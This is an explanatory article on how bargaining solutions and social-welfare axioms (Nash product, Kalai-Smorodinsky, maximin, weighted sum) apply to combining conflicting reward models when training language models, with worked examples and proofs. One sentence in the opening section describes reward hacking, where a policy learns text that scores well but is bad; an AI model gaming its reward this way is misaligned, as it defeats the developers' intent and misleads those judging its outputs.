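# Bargaining solutions for combining conflicting reward models in language model training

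## Why a language model is trained on several rewards at once

A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one outcome when two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. Economists have studied such rules since 1950. Researchers now also use them to train language models, treating the measures by which developers judge a model's responses as the parties. These measures conflict, but training has to change the model in a single direction.

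### How one reward trains a model

Each measure is a reward model: a model or program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Some are plain programs, such as a check that the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. Most are neural networks fitted to human choices. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer fits the network with the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

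$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the score. If the scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers the first response is 50%. If the first response scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 95%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) compares these scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, which also turn a rating difference into a chance of winning. Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$.

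The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every score changes no predicted choice, so the comparisons do not determine where zero lies. This is harmless with one reward model but can matter with several. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a constant to keep all scores positive, and notes that a different constant may change which policy comes out best.

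"Policy" is the standard word for the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Since the reward model is only an estimate of what people like, enough of this pressure produces text that scores well and is bad, a failure called reward hacking. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, give the usual form:

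$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as their probabilities move apart. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives two reasons for this penalty: it limits reward hacking and preserves the model's language ability. $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add to one. A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

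### Where the other rewards come from

Developers most often add a second reward model because they want responses to have more than one quality. People want responses that are helpful, harmless, correct and no longer than necessary, but a response can gain one of these qualities at the expense of another. A refusal, for example, is harmless but unhelpful. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) describes the usual practice as training a separate reward model for each objective and combining them with adjustable weights, and cites Meta's Llama 2-Chat as a system with two. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) also pairs a helpfulness model with a harmlessness model. Wang and colleagues test a milder pair, sentiment and conciseness.

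Another reason to use several rewards is that people have different preferences. Zhong and colleagues give a small example in which half the population values three answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If everyone's comparisons are pooled, each pair of answers splits evenly, so a single fitted reward model cannot distinguish the three. The choice is then left to chance and may fall on A or C, either of which is worth nothing to half the people. Two reward models, one for each half, retain the information that B is worth something to everybody. The mathematics is much the same as for rewards that measure separate qualities, and *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats several objectives and several groups within one framework.

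Developers can also train several reward models for the same quality, using different samples of the comparisons or different random starting values. Such an ensemble guards against errors in any one model. The models can disagree as sharply as those for helpfulness and harmlessness do, but their disagreement comes from estimation error, and nobody's interests are at stake. The same bargaining formulas apply, but it is unclear whether fairness between these models means anything.

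### A picture with two rewards

Given one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each policy can be plotted as a point, with its average helpfulness score on the horizontal axis and its average harmlessness score on the vertical axis. In an invented example, the model before training is at (10, 2). Training for helpfulness alone takes it to (30, 2), training for harmlessness alone takes it to (10, 8), and a compromise policy reaches (25, 5). A developer could also use a weighted coin toss to choose between two of these policies at each prompt, and the average scores would then fall on the straight line between their points. If nothing better is available, the reachable points fill the quadrilateral with those four corners.

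That area is the *feasible set*, which contains every combination of scores, one per reward model, that some allowed policy attains. The developer partly decides which policies are allowed, and a looser limit on distance from the starting model enlarges the area. The *Pareto frontier* is the part of the edge where neither score can rise without the other falling, here the bent line from (10, 8) through (25, 5) to (30, 2). The *disagreement point* is the pair of scores that counts as no gain, and the starting model's (10, 2) is a natural candidate. The *ideal point* combines the best scores attainable when each reward model is considered alone. Here it is (30, 8), which lies outside the area because the two reward models conflict.

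Write $u_k$ for the score on reward model $k$, $d_k$ for its disagreement score, $b_k$ for its ideal score and $w_k$ for a fixed weight. Four rules for choosing a point are then:

| Rule | In words | Maximises | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | largest total of the scores, each times a fixed weight | $\sum_k w_k u_k$ | (30, 2), with equal weights |
| Maximin, or egalitarian | largest value of the lowest gain | $\min_k (u_k - d_k)$ | (15, 7) |
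| Nash product | largest product of the gains | $\prod_k (u_k - d_k)$, with every gain positive | (25, 5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the same fraction of each possible gain, as large as possible | $t$, where $u_k = d_k + t\,(b_k - d_k)$ for every $k$ | (22, 5.6) |

Equal weights favor (30, 2), which totals 32, over the compromise policy, which totals 30. Maximin picks the point where both gains are 5. The Nash product is largest at the compromise policy, where it is 15 × 3 = 45. The Kalai-Smorodinsky point gives each reward model 60% of its possible gain, 12 out of 20 and 3.6 out of 6. Maximin is sometimes applied to the raw scores instead of the gains. Here that would pick (10, 8), because the harmlessness score is the lower of the two everywhere on the frontier.

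Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, introduced the product rule, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived theirs from a different set of axioms. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets both beside the egalitarian rule as three ways of turning several returns into one objective for reinforcement learning. Three of the four rules also belong to one family. Zhong and colleagues write the welfare of $M$ parties with positive values $v_m$ as

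$$W_\alpha(v) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m} v_m^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this is the equally weighted sum, up to a constant factor. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies the same way as the product. As $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity, only the lowest value counts. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is not in this family because it depends on the ideal point.

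The scores above are averages over many responses, but a developer can instead apply a rule to each response's scores and then average the results, which may favour a different policy. Wang and colleagues subtract the KL penalty once, after combining the rewards, whereas *Beyond Compromise* (2026) subtracts it from each objective's return. The two versions are equivalent for maximin and for a weighted sum whose weights add to one, but not for a product, because subtracting the same amount from every factor changes the ratios between them.

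### Bargaining without bargainers

Nash had bargaining between people in mind. In his example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, and no other trade gives a larger product of the two gains. However, Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that Nash's model treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same feasible set and the same disagreement point, however different they are physically. The model can therefore be applied to reward models, where average reward scores form the feasible set and the developer chooses the disagreement point.

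Kıbrıs also distinguishes two readings of a bargaining rule. It can describe what rational negotiators would agree on, as Nash intended, or prescribe an outcome, as an arbitrator might. Only the second reading makes sense for reward models, with the developer as arbitrator, and it has been used before where the parties are not agents. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats the tasks of a neural network as players at every training step, with the network's current parameters as the disagreement point. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) models one person's moral uncertainty as bargaining between moral theories, and describes the talk of bargaining as "only metaphorical".

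The bargaining metaphor is limited because a reward model, such as a harmlessness score, cannot refuse an agreement. In a real negotiation, agreement must be unanimous, and any party can bring about the disagreement outcome by refusing. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models such a negotiation between the maker of a general-purpose AI model and the firms that adapt it. They divide the revenue, and the adapters get a share partly because they can walk away. A reward model also cannot make threats, so the extension of the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) has no counterpart here. Only the people behind the scores can act strategically. An annotator or stakeholder group that knows how the developer will combine the reward models may benefit from exaggerating a preference. Zhong and colleagues assume that nobody does this, but they acknowledge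 later work showing that rules like theirs do not always reward honest answers.

When the parties are reward models instead of people, the most practical loss is the disagreement point. For people, this is the known or predicted outcome if talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no such fact for moral theories and conclude that one must simply choose a point that gives satisfactory results. Their candidates include the worst outcome for each party, the result of "doing nothing", and a lottery that lets one randomly drawn party decide everything. All three can be applied to reward models, and the choice among them can change which policy is selected. In the two-reward picture, doing nothing means keeping the starting model at (10, 2), and the Nash product then picks (25, 5). An even lottery between the two policies that each maximize one reward has average scores of (20, 5). Using that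 as the disagreement point moves the Nash product's pick to (22.5, 5.5), even though the available policies and the reward models are the same.

### Two ideas named after Nash

"Nash" in the title of a paper on language model training often refers to something else, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Munos and colleagues' *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* belongs here. Their method dispenses with scores. It trains a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability $\mathcal{P}$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, and it then looks for the policy

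$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

that is, the policy whose responses do best against the strongest competing policy. The two players' payoffs always add to one, so whatever one wins the other loses. There are no joint gains to divide and no disagreement point. The approach is useful where preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No assignment of scores can represent such a circle, but the game still has an equilibrium, which mixes the three answers. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea without further training: it samples several responses to a prompt, estimates the preference between each pair, and solves the resulting game for a probability distribution over the samples.

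The Nash bargaining solution requires scores, as well as gains that all sides can share. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses it in this sense, and so does *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). The second paper uses Navon and colleagues' procedure to compute a bargaining weight for each reward at every step of GRPO, a training method that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt.

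## The four rules and the axioms that define them

The four rules picked four different points in the two-reward picture, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one of them. Economists argue for a rule through axioms, which are properties that a rule can have or lack, such as never leaving a gain unclaimed. A characterisation theorem proves that exactly one rule has every property on a given list, so anyone who accepts the list must also accept that rule. Kıbrıs cautions that an axiom can be desirable in one application and inappropriate in another, and whether these axioms suit learned reward models is a separate question.

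We can compare all four rules on one small problem. Two parties must agree on a number $x$ between 0 and 1. Party 1 scores $u_1 = x$, party 2 scores $u_2 = \sqrt{1-x}$, and both score 0 if they fail to agree. Kıbrıs uses these payoffs for a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, where $1-x$ is the tariff that the candidate keeps on European goods. The Pareto frontier curves outward from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the feasible set is the region between it and the axes, and the ideal point is (1, 1).

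With equal weights, the sum $x + \sqrt{1-x}$ is largest at $x = 0.75$, where $\sqrt{1-x} = \tfrac12$. The product $x\sqrt{1-x}$ is largest at $x = \tfrac23$. Each party could get at most 1, so equal gains are also equal fractions of the possible gain. Maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore both give $x = \sqrt{1-x}$, or $x \approx 0.618$.

| Rule | Choice of $x$ | Scores | Choice of $x$ after doubling $u_1$ |
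|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.75 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.9375 |
| Nash product | 0.667 | (0.667, 0.577) | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | (0.618, 0.618) | 0.618 |
| Maximin | 0.618 | (0.618, 0.618) | 0.390 |

The last column doubles party 1's score, $u_1 = 2x$, without changing the options or either party's preferences. The sum's choice moves most of the remaining way towards party 1, because each step in $x$ now adds twice as much to the total. Maximin's choice moves away from party 1, because party 1 now reaches any given score with half the $x$. The product doubles everywhere, so its peak stays in the same place, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction for party 1 is $2x/2$, the same as before. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives a parallel case from game theory, in which rescaling one player's payoffs changes the apparent efficiency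 loss from selfish play when efficiency is measured by the sum, but not when it is measured by the product.

### Nash's theorem

Nash began by assuming that a single person can rank prospects, including gambles such as a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac, and that the ranking meets a few consistency conditions. It follows that each prospect can be given a number that reflects its rank, with a gamble's number equal to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. If $u$ represents a person's preferences in this way, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$.

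Both facts shape the theory. Gambles fill in the straight line between any two feasible points, as the coin toss between policies did, so the feasible set is convex. All the theorems here rely on that, and also on the set being bounded and including its own edge. And because nothing about a person's preferences distinguishes $u$ from $2u + 5$, the outcome should not depend on which of them the analyst writes down. Nash set the zero of each scale at the disagreement point and left the unit free. Later authors list this freedom as an axiom, and the theorem then has four:

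1. Pareto efficiency: the chosen point lies on the Pareto frontier.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, they receive the same score.
3. Scale invariance: multiplying one party's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which agreement the rule selects.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the rule still chooses it.

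Nash interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill. He justified independence by arguing that if two people would choose some bargain from a large set, they should be willing to agree beforehand to consider only a smaller set that contains it, and that this should not change their choice. He did not name the axiom. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the name "contraction independence", which does not presuppose that the removed options were irrelevant, and notes that Nash had misgivings about the axiom by 1953.

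The theorem is that the Nash product is the only rule with all four properties. It is easy to check that the product has them, but harder to prove that no other rule does. The example shows how that harder proof works.

The first step is to rescale the scores so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1), which scale invariance permits. In the example, that point is (0.667, 0.577), so the new scores are $v_1 = 1.5\,u_1$ and $v_2 = 1.73\,u_2$.

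After rescaling, no feasible point has $v_1 + v_2$ greater than 2. Suppose one did, say $(1+a,\, 1+b)$ with $a + b > 0$. By convexity, the points a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from (1, 1) towards it are feasible too, and their product is

$$(1+\varepsilon a)(1+\varepsilon b) = 1 + \varepsilon(a+b) + \varepsilon^2 ab$$

For small enough $\varepsilon$ this exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption that (1, 1) has the largest product. The sums in the example are consistent with this argument, since $v_1 + v_2$ is 1.991 at $x = 0.75$, 1.998 at $x = 0.618$ and exactly 2 at $x = \tfrac23$.

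The whole feasible set therefore lies on one side of the line $v_1 + v_2 = 2$. Nash drew a large square around it with one side on that line, placed so that swapping the parties leaves the square unchanged. If the whole square were feasible, symmetry would require equal scores and efficiency would require a point on the line, and only (1, 1) meets both conditions. The actual feasible set is part of the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is still the choice. Undoing the rescaling gives $x = \tfrac23$.

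In the proof's rescaled units, the Nash point has the largest equally weighted sum and gives both parties the same gain, so rules that maximise the sum or equalise the gains would also choose it. In the original units, it maximises a weighted sum whose weights are 1.5 and 1.73, the reciprocals of the two gains. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce the Nash choice, but the right weights depend on the gains at the Nash point itself.

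*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that replacing the efficiency axiom with the requirement that every party end up better off than at the disagreement point still gives the Nash rule. Without symmetry, the remaining axioms allow a class of rules that maximise $\prod_k (u_k - d_k)^{p_k}$, where the exponents add to one and express bargaining power. In the example this gives $x = 2p_1/(1+p_1)$, so an exponent of ¾ for party 1 moves the choice to 0.857 and an exponent of ⅓ moves it to 0.5. The choice still does not depend on the units of any party's utility, so the exponents are a different kind of weight from those in a weighted sum.

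Scale invariance covers only stretching and shifting a score. If party 2's score were $1-x$ instead of its square root, the problem would be symmetric and the Nash choice would be 0.5. The square root preserves party 2's ranking of the sure outcomes but moves the choice to 0.667. Kıbrıs interprets the square root's curvature as aversion to risk, which gives the more cautious party a worse outcome. One could require a rule to ignore every change that preserves the parties' rankings, but Kıbrıs reports a 1969 theorem by Shapley that, for two parties, only dictatorship and permanent disagreement meet this requirement. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, avoid this limitation by replacing each score with its rank among candidate solutions. Their choice no longer changes when someone takes the logarithm of one objective,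 but it now depends on how they sampled the candidates.

### Individual monotonicity in place of independence

Critics attack independence of irrelevant alternatives more than any other axiom. Thomson traces one objection to Luce and Raiffa, who pointed out in 1957 that the options removed may all have favored the same party. Suppose party 1 in the example can no longer score above 0.8. Party 1 loses the agreements it liked best, while party 2 can still hope for anything up to 1. The Nash choice stays at 0.667 because that point is still available. Someone who sees a compromise as a balance between what the parties could hope for will think party 1's claim has weakened.

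The cap changes the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule's choice. The ideal point becomes (0.8, 1), so equal fractions now require $x/0.8 = \sqrt{1-x}$, and the chosen $x$ falls from 0.618 to 0.542. Each party gets 68% of its possible gain. This change is a mistake unless options that nobody would select can still be evidence about what is fair.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, a party must not end up worse off when the feasible set grows without changing any other party's best attainable score. They proved that, for two parties, only one rule satisfies all four axioms.

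This proof goes from a small set to a large one, the reverse of Nash's. We rescale the scores so that the ideal point is (1, 1), as it already is in the example. We then take the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.618, 0.618). It lies inside the feasible set, is symmetric and has the same ideal point, so by symmetry and efficiency its solution is (0.618, 0.618). Expanding the quadrilateral to the full feasible set leaves each party's best score unchanged, so neither party's score at the solution may fall. Since (0.618, 0.618) is on the full set's Pareto frontier, no other feasible point gives both parties at least 0.618, and the solution stays the same.

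The Nash product fails this test. By symmetry, it also chooses (0.618, 0.618) in the quadrilateral, but in the full set it chooses (0.667, 0.577). Party 2 is worse off even though the full set adds options, removes none, and leaves each party's best score unchanged. The weighted sum also fails, with a larger loss for party 2, whose score drops from 0.618 to 0.5.

However, individual monotonicity does not prevent a party's score from falling when every earlier agreement is still available. For example, lifting the cap of 0.8 lowers party 2's score under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule from 0.677 to 0.618. This does not violate the axiom because party 1's best score has risen.

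### Equal gains

Under the egalitarian rule, which is maximin applied to the gains, nobody loses when the feasible set grows, whatever happens to anyone's best score. This property is called strong monotonicity. Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) supplied the basis for the rule. His theorem, in the form that Kıbrıs proves for two parties, shows that the egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak form of efficiency and invariance to added constants.

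The proof resembles the previous one. Let $e$ be the largest gain that both parties can have at once, 0.618 in the example. The square with corners (0, 0), ($e$, 0), (0, $e$) and ($e$, $e$) lies inside the feasible set, and by symmetry and efficiency the solution on the square is ($e$, $e$). Neither party may lose when the square is expanded to the full set, so both must still gain at least $e$, and ($e$, $e$) is the only feasible point where they do.

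Kalai's rule is only weakly efficient, meaning that it excludes a point if everyone could do better but may accept one where one party could do better without hurting the other. Suppose party 1 can score anything up to 2 and party 2 anything up to 1, with no conflict between them. The rule equalizes their gains at (1, 1), although party 1 could score 2 without reducing party 2's score. The rule also depends on the units of the scores, which is why its choice moved from 0.618 to 0.390. Kıbrıs explains that the egalitarian rule treats the parties' payoffs as comparable, so a payoff number means more than a place in one party's own ranking. Kalai's wider class of proportional rules fixes the gains in some ratio other than one to one. After party 1's score is doubled, a ratio of two to one restores the old choice, but someone has to choose that ratio because the preferences don't determine it.

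### Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum

The case for the weighted sum comes from a theorem in welfare economics that Harsanyi published in 1955. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises the theorem as needing two premises. The first is that individuals and society are all rational in the expected-utility sense, meaning that each values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. The second is Pareto indifference, which requires society to be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.

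The sum then follows in a few steps. By Pareto indifference, the social value of an option can depend only on the list of individual scores, so it is some function $W(u_1, \dots, u_n)$. Take an even gamble between two options. Each individual's score for the gamble is halfway between the two scores, and society's value for it is halfway between the two social values. $W$ therefore turns midpoints into midpoints, and the same holds for gambles at any odds. Only a function with a constant slope in every direction does this:

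$$W(u) = \sum_k w_k u_k + c$$

To guarantee positive weights, Pareto indifference is not enough; society must also favor any change that helps someone and hurts nobody. The theorem does not determine how large the weights should be either, and *Welfarist Control Design* notes that choosing their size involves comparisons between people. Doubling $u_1$ and halving $w_1$ cancel out, so a weight is meaningful only relative to the unit of the score it multiplies.

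People dispute Harsanyi's premise that society averages over gambles, valuing each gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes. In the example, $x = 1$ gives party 1 everything and $x = 0$ gives party 2 everything. The equally weighted sum of expected scores is 1 for either outcome and for a coin toss between them. The product of expected scores is 0 for either certain outcome and ¼ for the coin toss. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer than giving everything to one party has to reject the premise, so Harsanyi's argument no longer applies to them.

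The sum also does not depend on the disagreement point. If party 2 could score 0.6 without an agreement, maximizing the equally weighted sum would still give $x = 0.75$ and leave party 2 with 0.5. Kıbrıs mentions the obvious remedy of restricting the choice to points where nobody falls below their disagreement score. He adds that the sum need not have a single maximum. If $u_2$ were $1-x$, every $x$ would give a total of 1.

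A variant that Kıbrıs attributes to Dhillon and Mertens (1999) achieves scale invariance by dividing each party's score by its range, the distance between its worst and best values. Doubling $u_1$ then has no effect. But the weights now depend on the most extreme options, so the rule no longer satisfies independence. If party 1 can score no more than 0.8, its weight rises to 1.25 and the choice moves from 0.75 to 0.8. The same cap moved the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice down, from 0.618 to 0.542. The cap therefore favors party 1 under the first rule and party 2 under the second, even though both rules normalise by the best attainable score.

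### The product as a measure of welfare

Kaneko and Nakamura showed in 1979 that, even without bargaining, the product has a claim to be the right welfare function, meaning one that ranks all the points instead of selecting one. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, describes their result as a proof that no other welfare function meets the classical conditions of social choice without comparing utilities between people. Ghosh lists properties including scale invariance, symmetry and "independence of unconcerned agents", which means that people whose scores are the same under two options don't affect how those options are ranked, because their factors cancel when one product is divided by the other. The product also favors transfers from better-off to worse-off parties, unless the recipient's relative gain is much smaller than the donor's relative loss.

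This result belongs to a literature about which comparisons between people are meaningful. At one extreme, only individual rankings are known and no comparisons between people are possible. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining such rankings of three or more options can satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) derives which formulas become permissible as more comparisons become possible. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, use this work to choose a welfare measure for sharing public resources such as fast highway lanes. They consider the case where the size of a gain is meaningful for each person but cannot be compared between people. The Nash product, possibly with exponents, is then the only function that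 respects Pareto improvements and independence.

Authors use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for two different axioms. Nash's axiom requires that the chosen option stay the choice when other options are removed. The social-choice axiom requires that the ranking of two options depend only on the scores of those two options. Someone can accept either axiom without accepting the other.

The welfare result also requires a benchmark, an outcome that is worst for everyone, from which to measure gains. Elokda and colleagues stress that the conditions are impossible to satisfy together without it. In the example, adding 5 to every score of party 1 should not change the choice, because the constant carries no information. But multiplying the raw scores instead of the gains gives $(x+5)\sqrt{1-x}$, which is largest at $x = 0$, so the choice moves from 0.667 to party 1's worst outcome. Measuring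 gains from a benchmark that is also raised by 5 returns the choice to 0.667.

Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, dispute the moral reading of these axioms. They argue that assessing fairness means comparing how well off people are, so an axiom that rules out such comparisons removes information the assessment needs. They make the same complaint about the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. They also object that an unfair disagreement point can lead to an unfair outcome even when the bargaining itself is rational. Where the scores are comparable, these are good reasons to use maximin or a weighted sum instead, because scale invariance would discard what is known about how they compare.

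Chen and Hooker write the family that joins the sum, the product and the minimum as follows, for gains $u_k$ and a parameter $a \geq 0$:

$$F_a(u) = \frac{1}{1-a}\sum_k u_k^{\,1-a} \quad (a \neq 1), \qquad F_1(u) = \sum_k \log u_k$$

This gives the same choices as Zhong and colleagues' family, with $1-a$ in place of $\alpha$, so the sum is at $a = 0$, the product at $a = 1$ and maximin at the limit of large $a$. In the example, the choice moves smoothly from one named rule to the next:

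| $a$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 11 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of $x$ | 0.75 | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.624 | 0.618 |

The parameter $a$ sets the rate at which one party's gain can be traded for the other's. If party 1's gain is larger than party 2's, one extra unit for party 2 is worth a loss of $(u_1/u_2)^a$ units for party 1. When party 1's gain is four times party 2's, the acceptable loss is one unit at $a = 0$, four at $a = 1$ and sixteen at $a = 2$. Chen and Hooker find the family hard to use in practice because $a$ has no obvious meaning apart from this formula, and typical applications give no indication of what its value should be.

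Only the rule with $a = 1$ makes a choice that doesn't depend on the units of each party's utility. When $a \neq 1$, multiplying party 1's gains by $c$ multiplies its term by $c^{\,1-a}$, so a scale factor $c > 1$ moves the choice towards party 1 if $a < 1$ and away from it if $a > 1$. For example, doubling $u_1$ moves the choice from 0.690 to 0.787 at $a = 0.5$, and from 0.647 to 0.550 at $a = 2$. At $a = 1$, doubling only adds a constant to the logarithm, so the choice stays the same. The sum and maximin are at opposite ends of the family, which is why they moved in opposite directions in the rescaling example.

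### Three or more parties

Nash's theorem extends to any number of parties, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's does not. Roth (1979) proved in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* that with three or more parties, no rule combines efficiency and symmetry with even a restricted form of monotonicity. Under this restricted form, nobody may lose if the feasible set grows and everyone's best score stays the same.

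Roth's proof uses only two feasible sets. In its three-party version, the small set contains disagreement at (0, 0, 0), the agreements (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and all mixtures of these. Every efficient point is a mixture of the two agreements and gives party 3 a score of 1. The large set contains every combination in which each party scores between 0 and 1 and the total is at most 2. This set is symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each party ⅔. But the large set includes the small one and has the same ideal point, (1, 1, 1), so monotonicity requires party 3 to score at least 1 there too, which contradicts the score of ⅔.

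The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also fails on the small set. It must select a point on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and the only feasible one is (0, 0, 0), so nobody gains anything even though (½, ½, 1) is available. The failure is milder if parties can discard part of their score. Then (½, ½, ½) becomes feasible and the rule selects it, but party 3 could still gain another half point without reducing the others' scores. Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015), in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions*, later proved that efficiency and monotonicity conflict even without symmetry.

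The usual repair gives up exact equality. Among the efficient points, it selects the one where the smallest fraction of possible gain is as large as possible:

$$\max_{u \,\in\, \text{Pareto frontier}} \;\min_k \frac{u_k - d_k}{b_k - d_k}$$

In Roth's small set, the result is (½, ½, 1). If the line to the ideal point meets the Pareto frontier, the repaired rule and the original agree. Binois and colleagues credit this version to Hougaard and Tvede (2003) and apply it to problems with four, six, eight and nine objectives. It also works on a finite list of candidates, where exact equality is seldom attainable.

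Several points can tie on the smallest fraction. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, broke such ties by comparing the next smallest fraction, and so on, and proved that only this rule satisfies a certain list of axioms for any number of parties. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, write that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has no axiomatic basis for three or more objectives. Imai's theorem provides one for the lexicographic version, but with weaker axioms than in the two-party case. Monotonicity holds only between comparable problems, and independence returns only for changes that leave the ideal point the same. Roth's theorem also applies to the lexicographic rule, under which party 3 falls from 1 to ⅔ when Roth's small set grows into his large one. Monotonicity was the reason for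 preferring the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to the Nash product, and that reason is considerably weaker with three or more parties.

### The rules against the axioms

The rules compare as follows for two parties and a convex feasible set, with maximin applied to gains. "Shifts only" means that adding a constant to a party's scores doesn't change the rule's choice, provided the disagreement point moves with the scores, but multiplying the scores by a constant can.

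| Rule | Pareto efficiency | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | yes, with positive weights | with equal weights | shifts only | yes | no | no |
| Maximin | weak form | yes | shifts only | yes | yes | yes |
| Nash product | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

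## Which axioms suit learned reward models

Whether a developer should want an axiom depends on what the reward models' scores mean. In Nash's theory, each person's utilities come from that person's choices between gambles. A reward model's scores usually come from many people's choices between pairs of responses, or from a hand-written program.

### What the unit of a score measures

The Bradley-Terry formula fixes the unit of a score but not its zero point. A one-point lead always corresponds to a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, so scores spread out more when annotators agree more. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the share of correct labels depends on both the annotators' ability and the distance between the responses. The fitted gap reflects both, so a narrow spread can mean similar responses or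 careless annotators.

Careless labeling alone can greatly shrink the fitted reward gap between two responses. Suppose the responses are three points apart, so that annotators prefer the better one 95% of the time. If annotators mistakenly flip a random fifth of the labels, the recorded preference drops to 77% and the fitted gap drops to 1.2 points.

An error like this matters to any rule that depends on units. In the two-reward example, the frontier runs from (10, 8) through (25, 5) to (30, 2), with helpfulness first, and the equally weighted sum selects (30, 2). If cleaner labels doubled every harmlessness score, the total would be 34 at that policy and 35 at the compromise policy, originally (25, 5), so the sum would switch to the compromise even though nobody's view of what is harmful had changed. The Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would select the same policy before and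 after. The argument for scale invariance is even simpler when one of the rewards is a program, because a correctness check that returns 0 or 1 could just as well return 0 or 10, and there is no data-based reason to prefer either.

### When spread might be strength of preference

Utilitarians reply that the spread of scores can carry information that a fair rule needs. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) finds that most attempts to aggregate values in AI use some form of the utilitarian sum. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces the usual technical argument for this approach to Harsanyi's theorem, but argues that non-utilitarian rules may often work better in practice, even for someone who accepts the utilitarian ideal.

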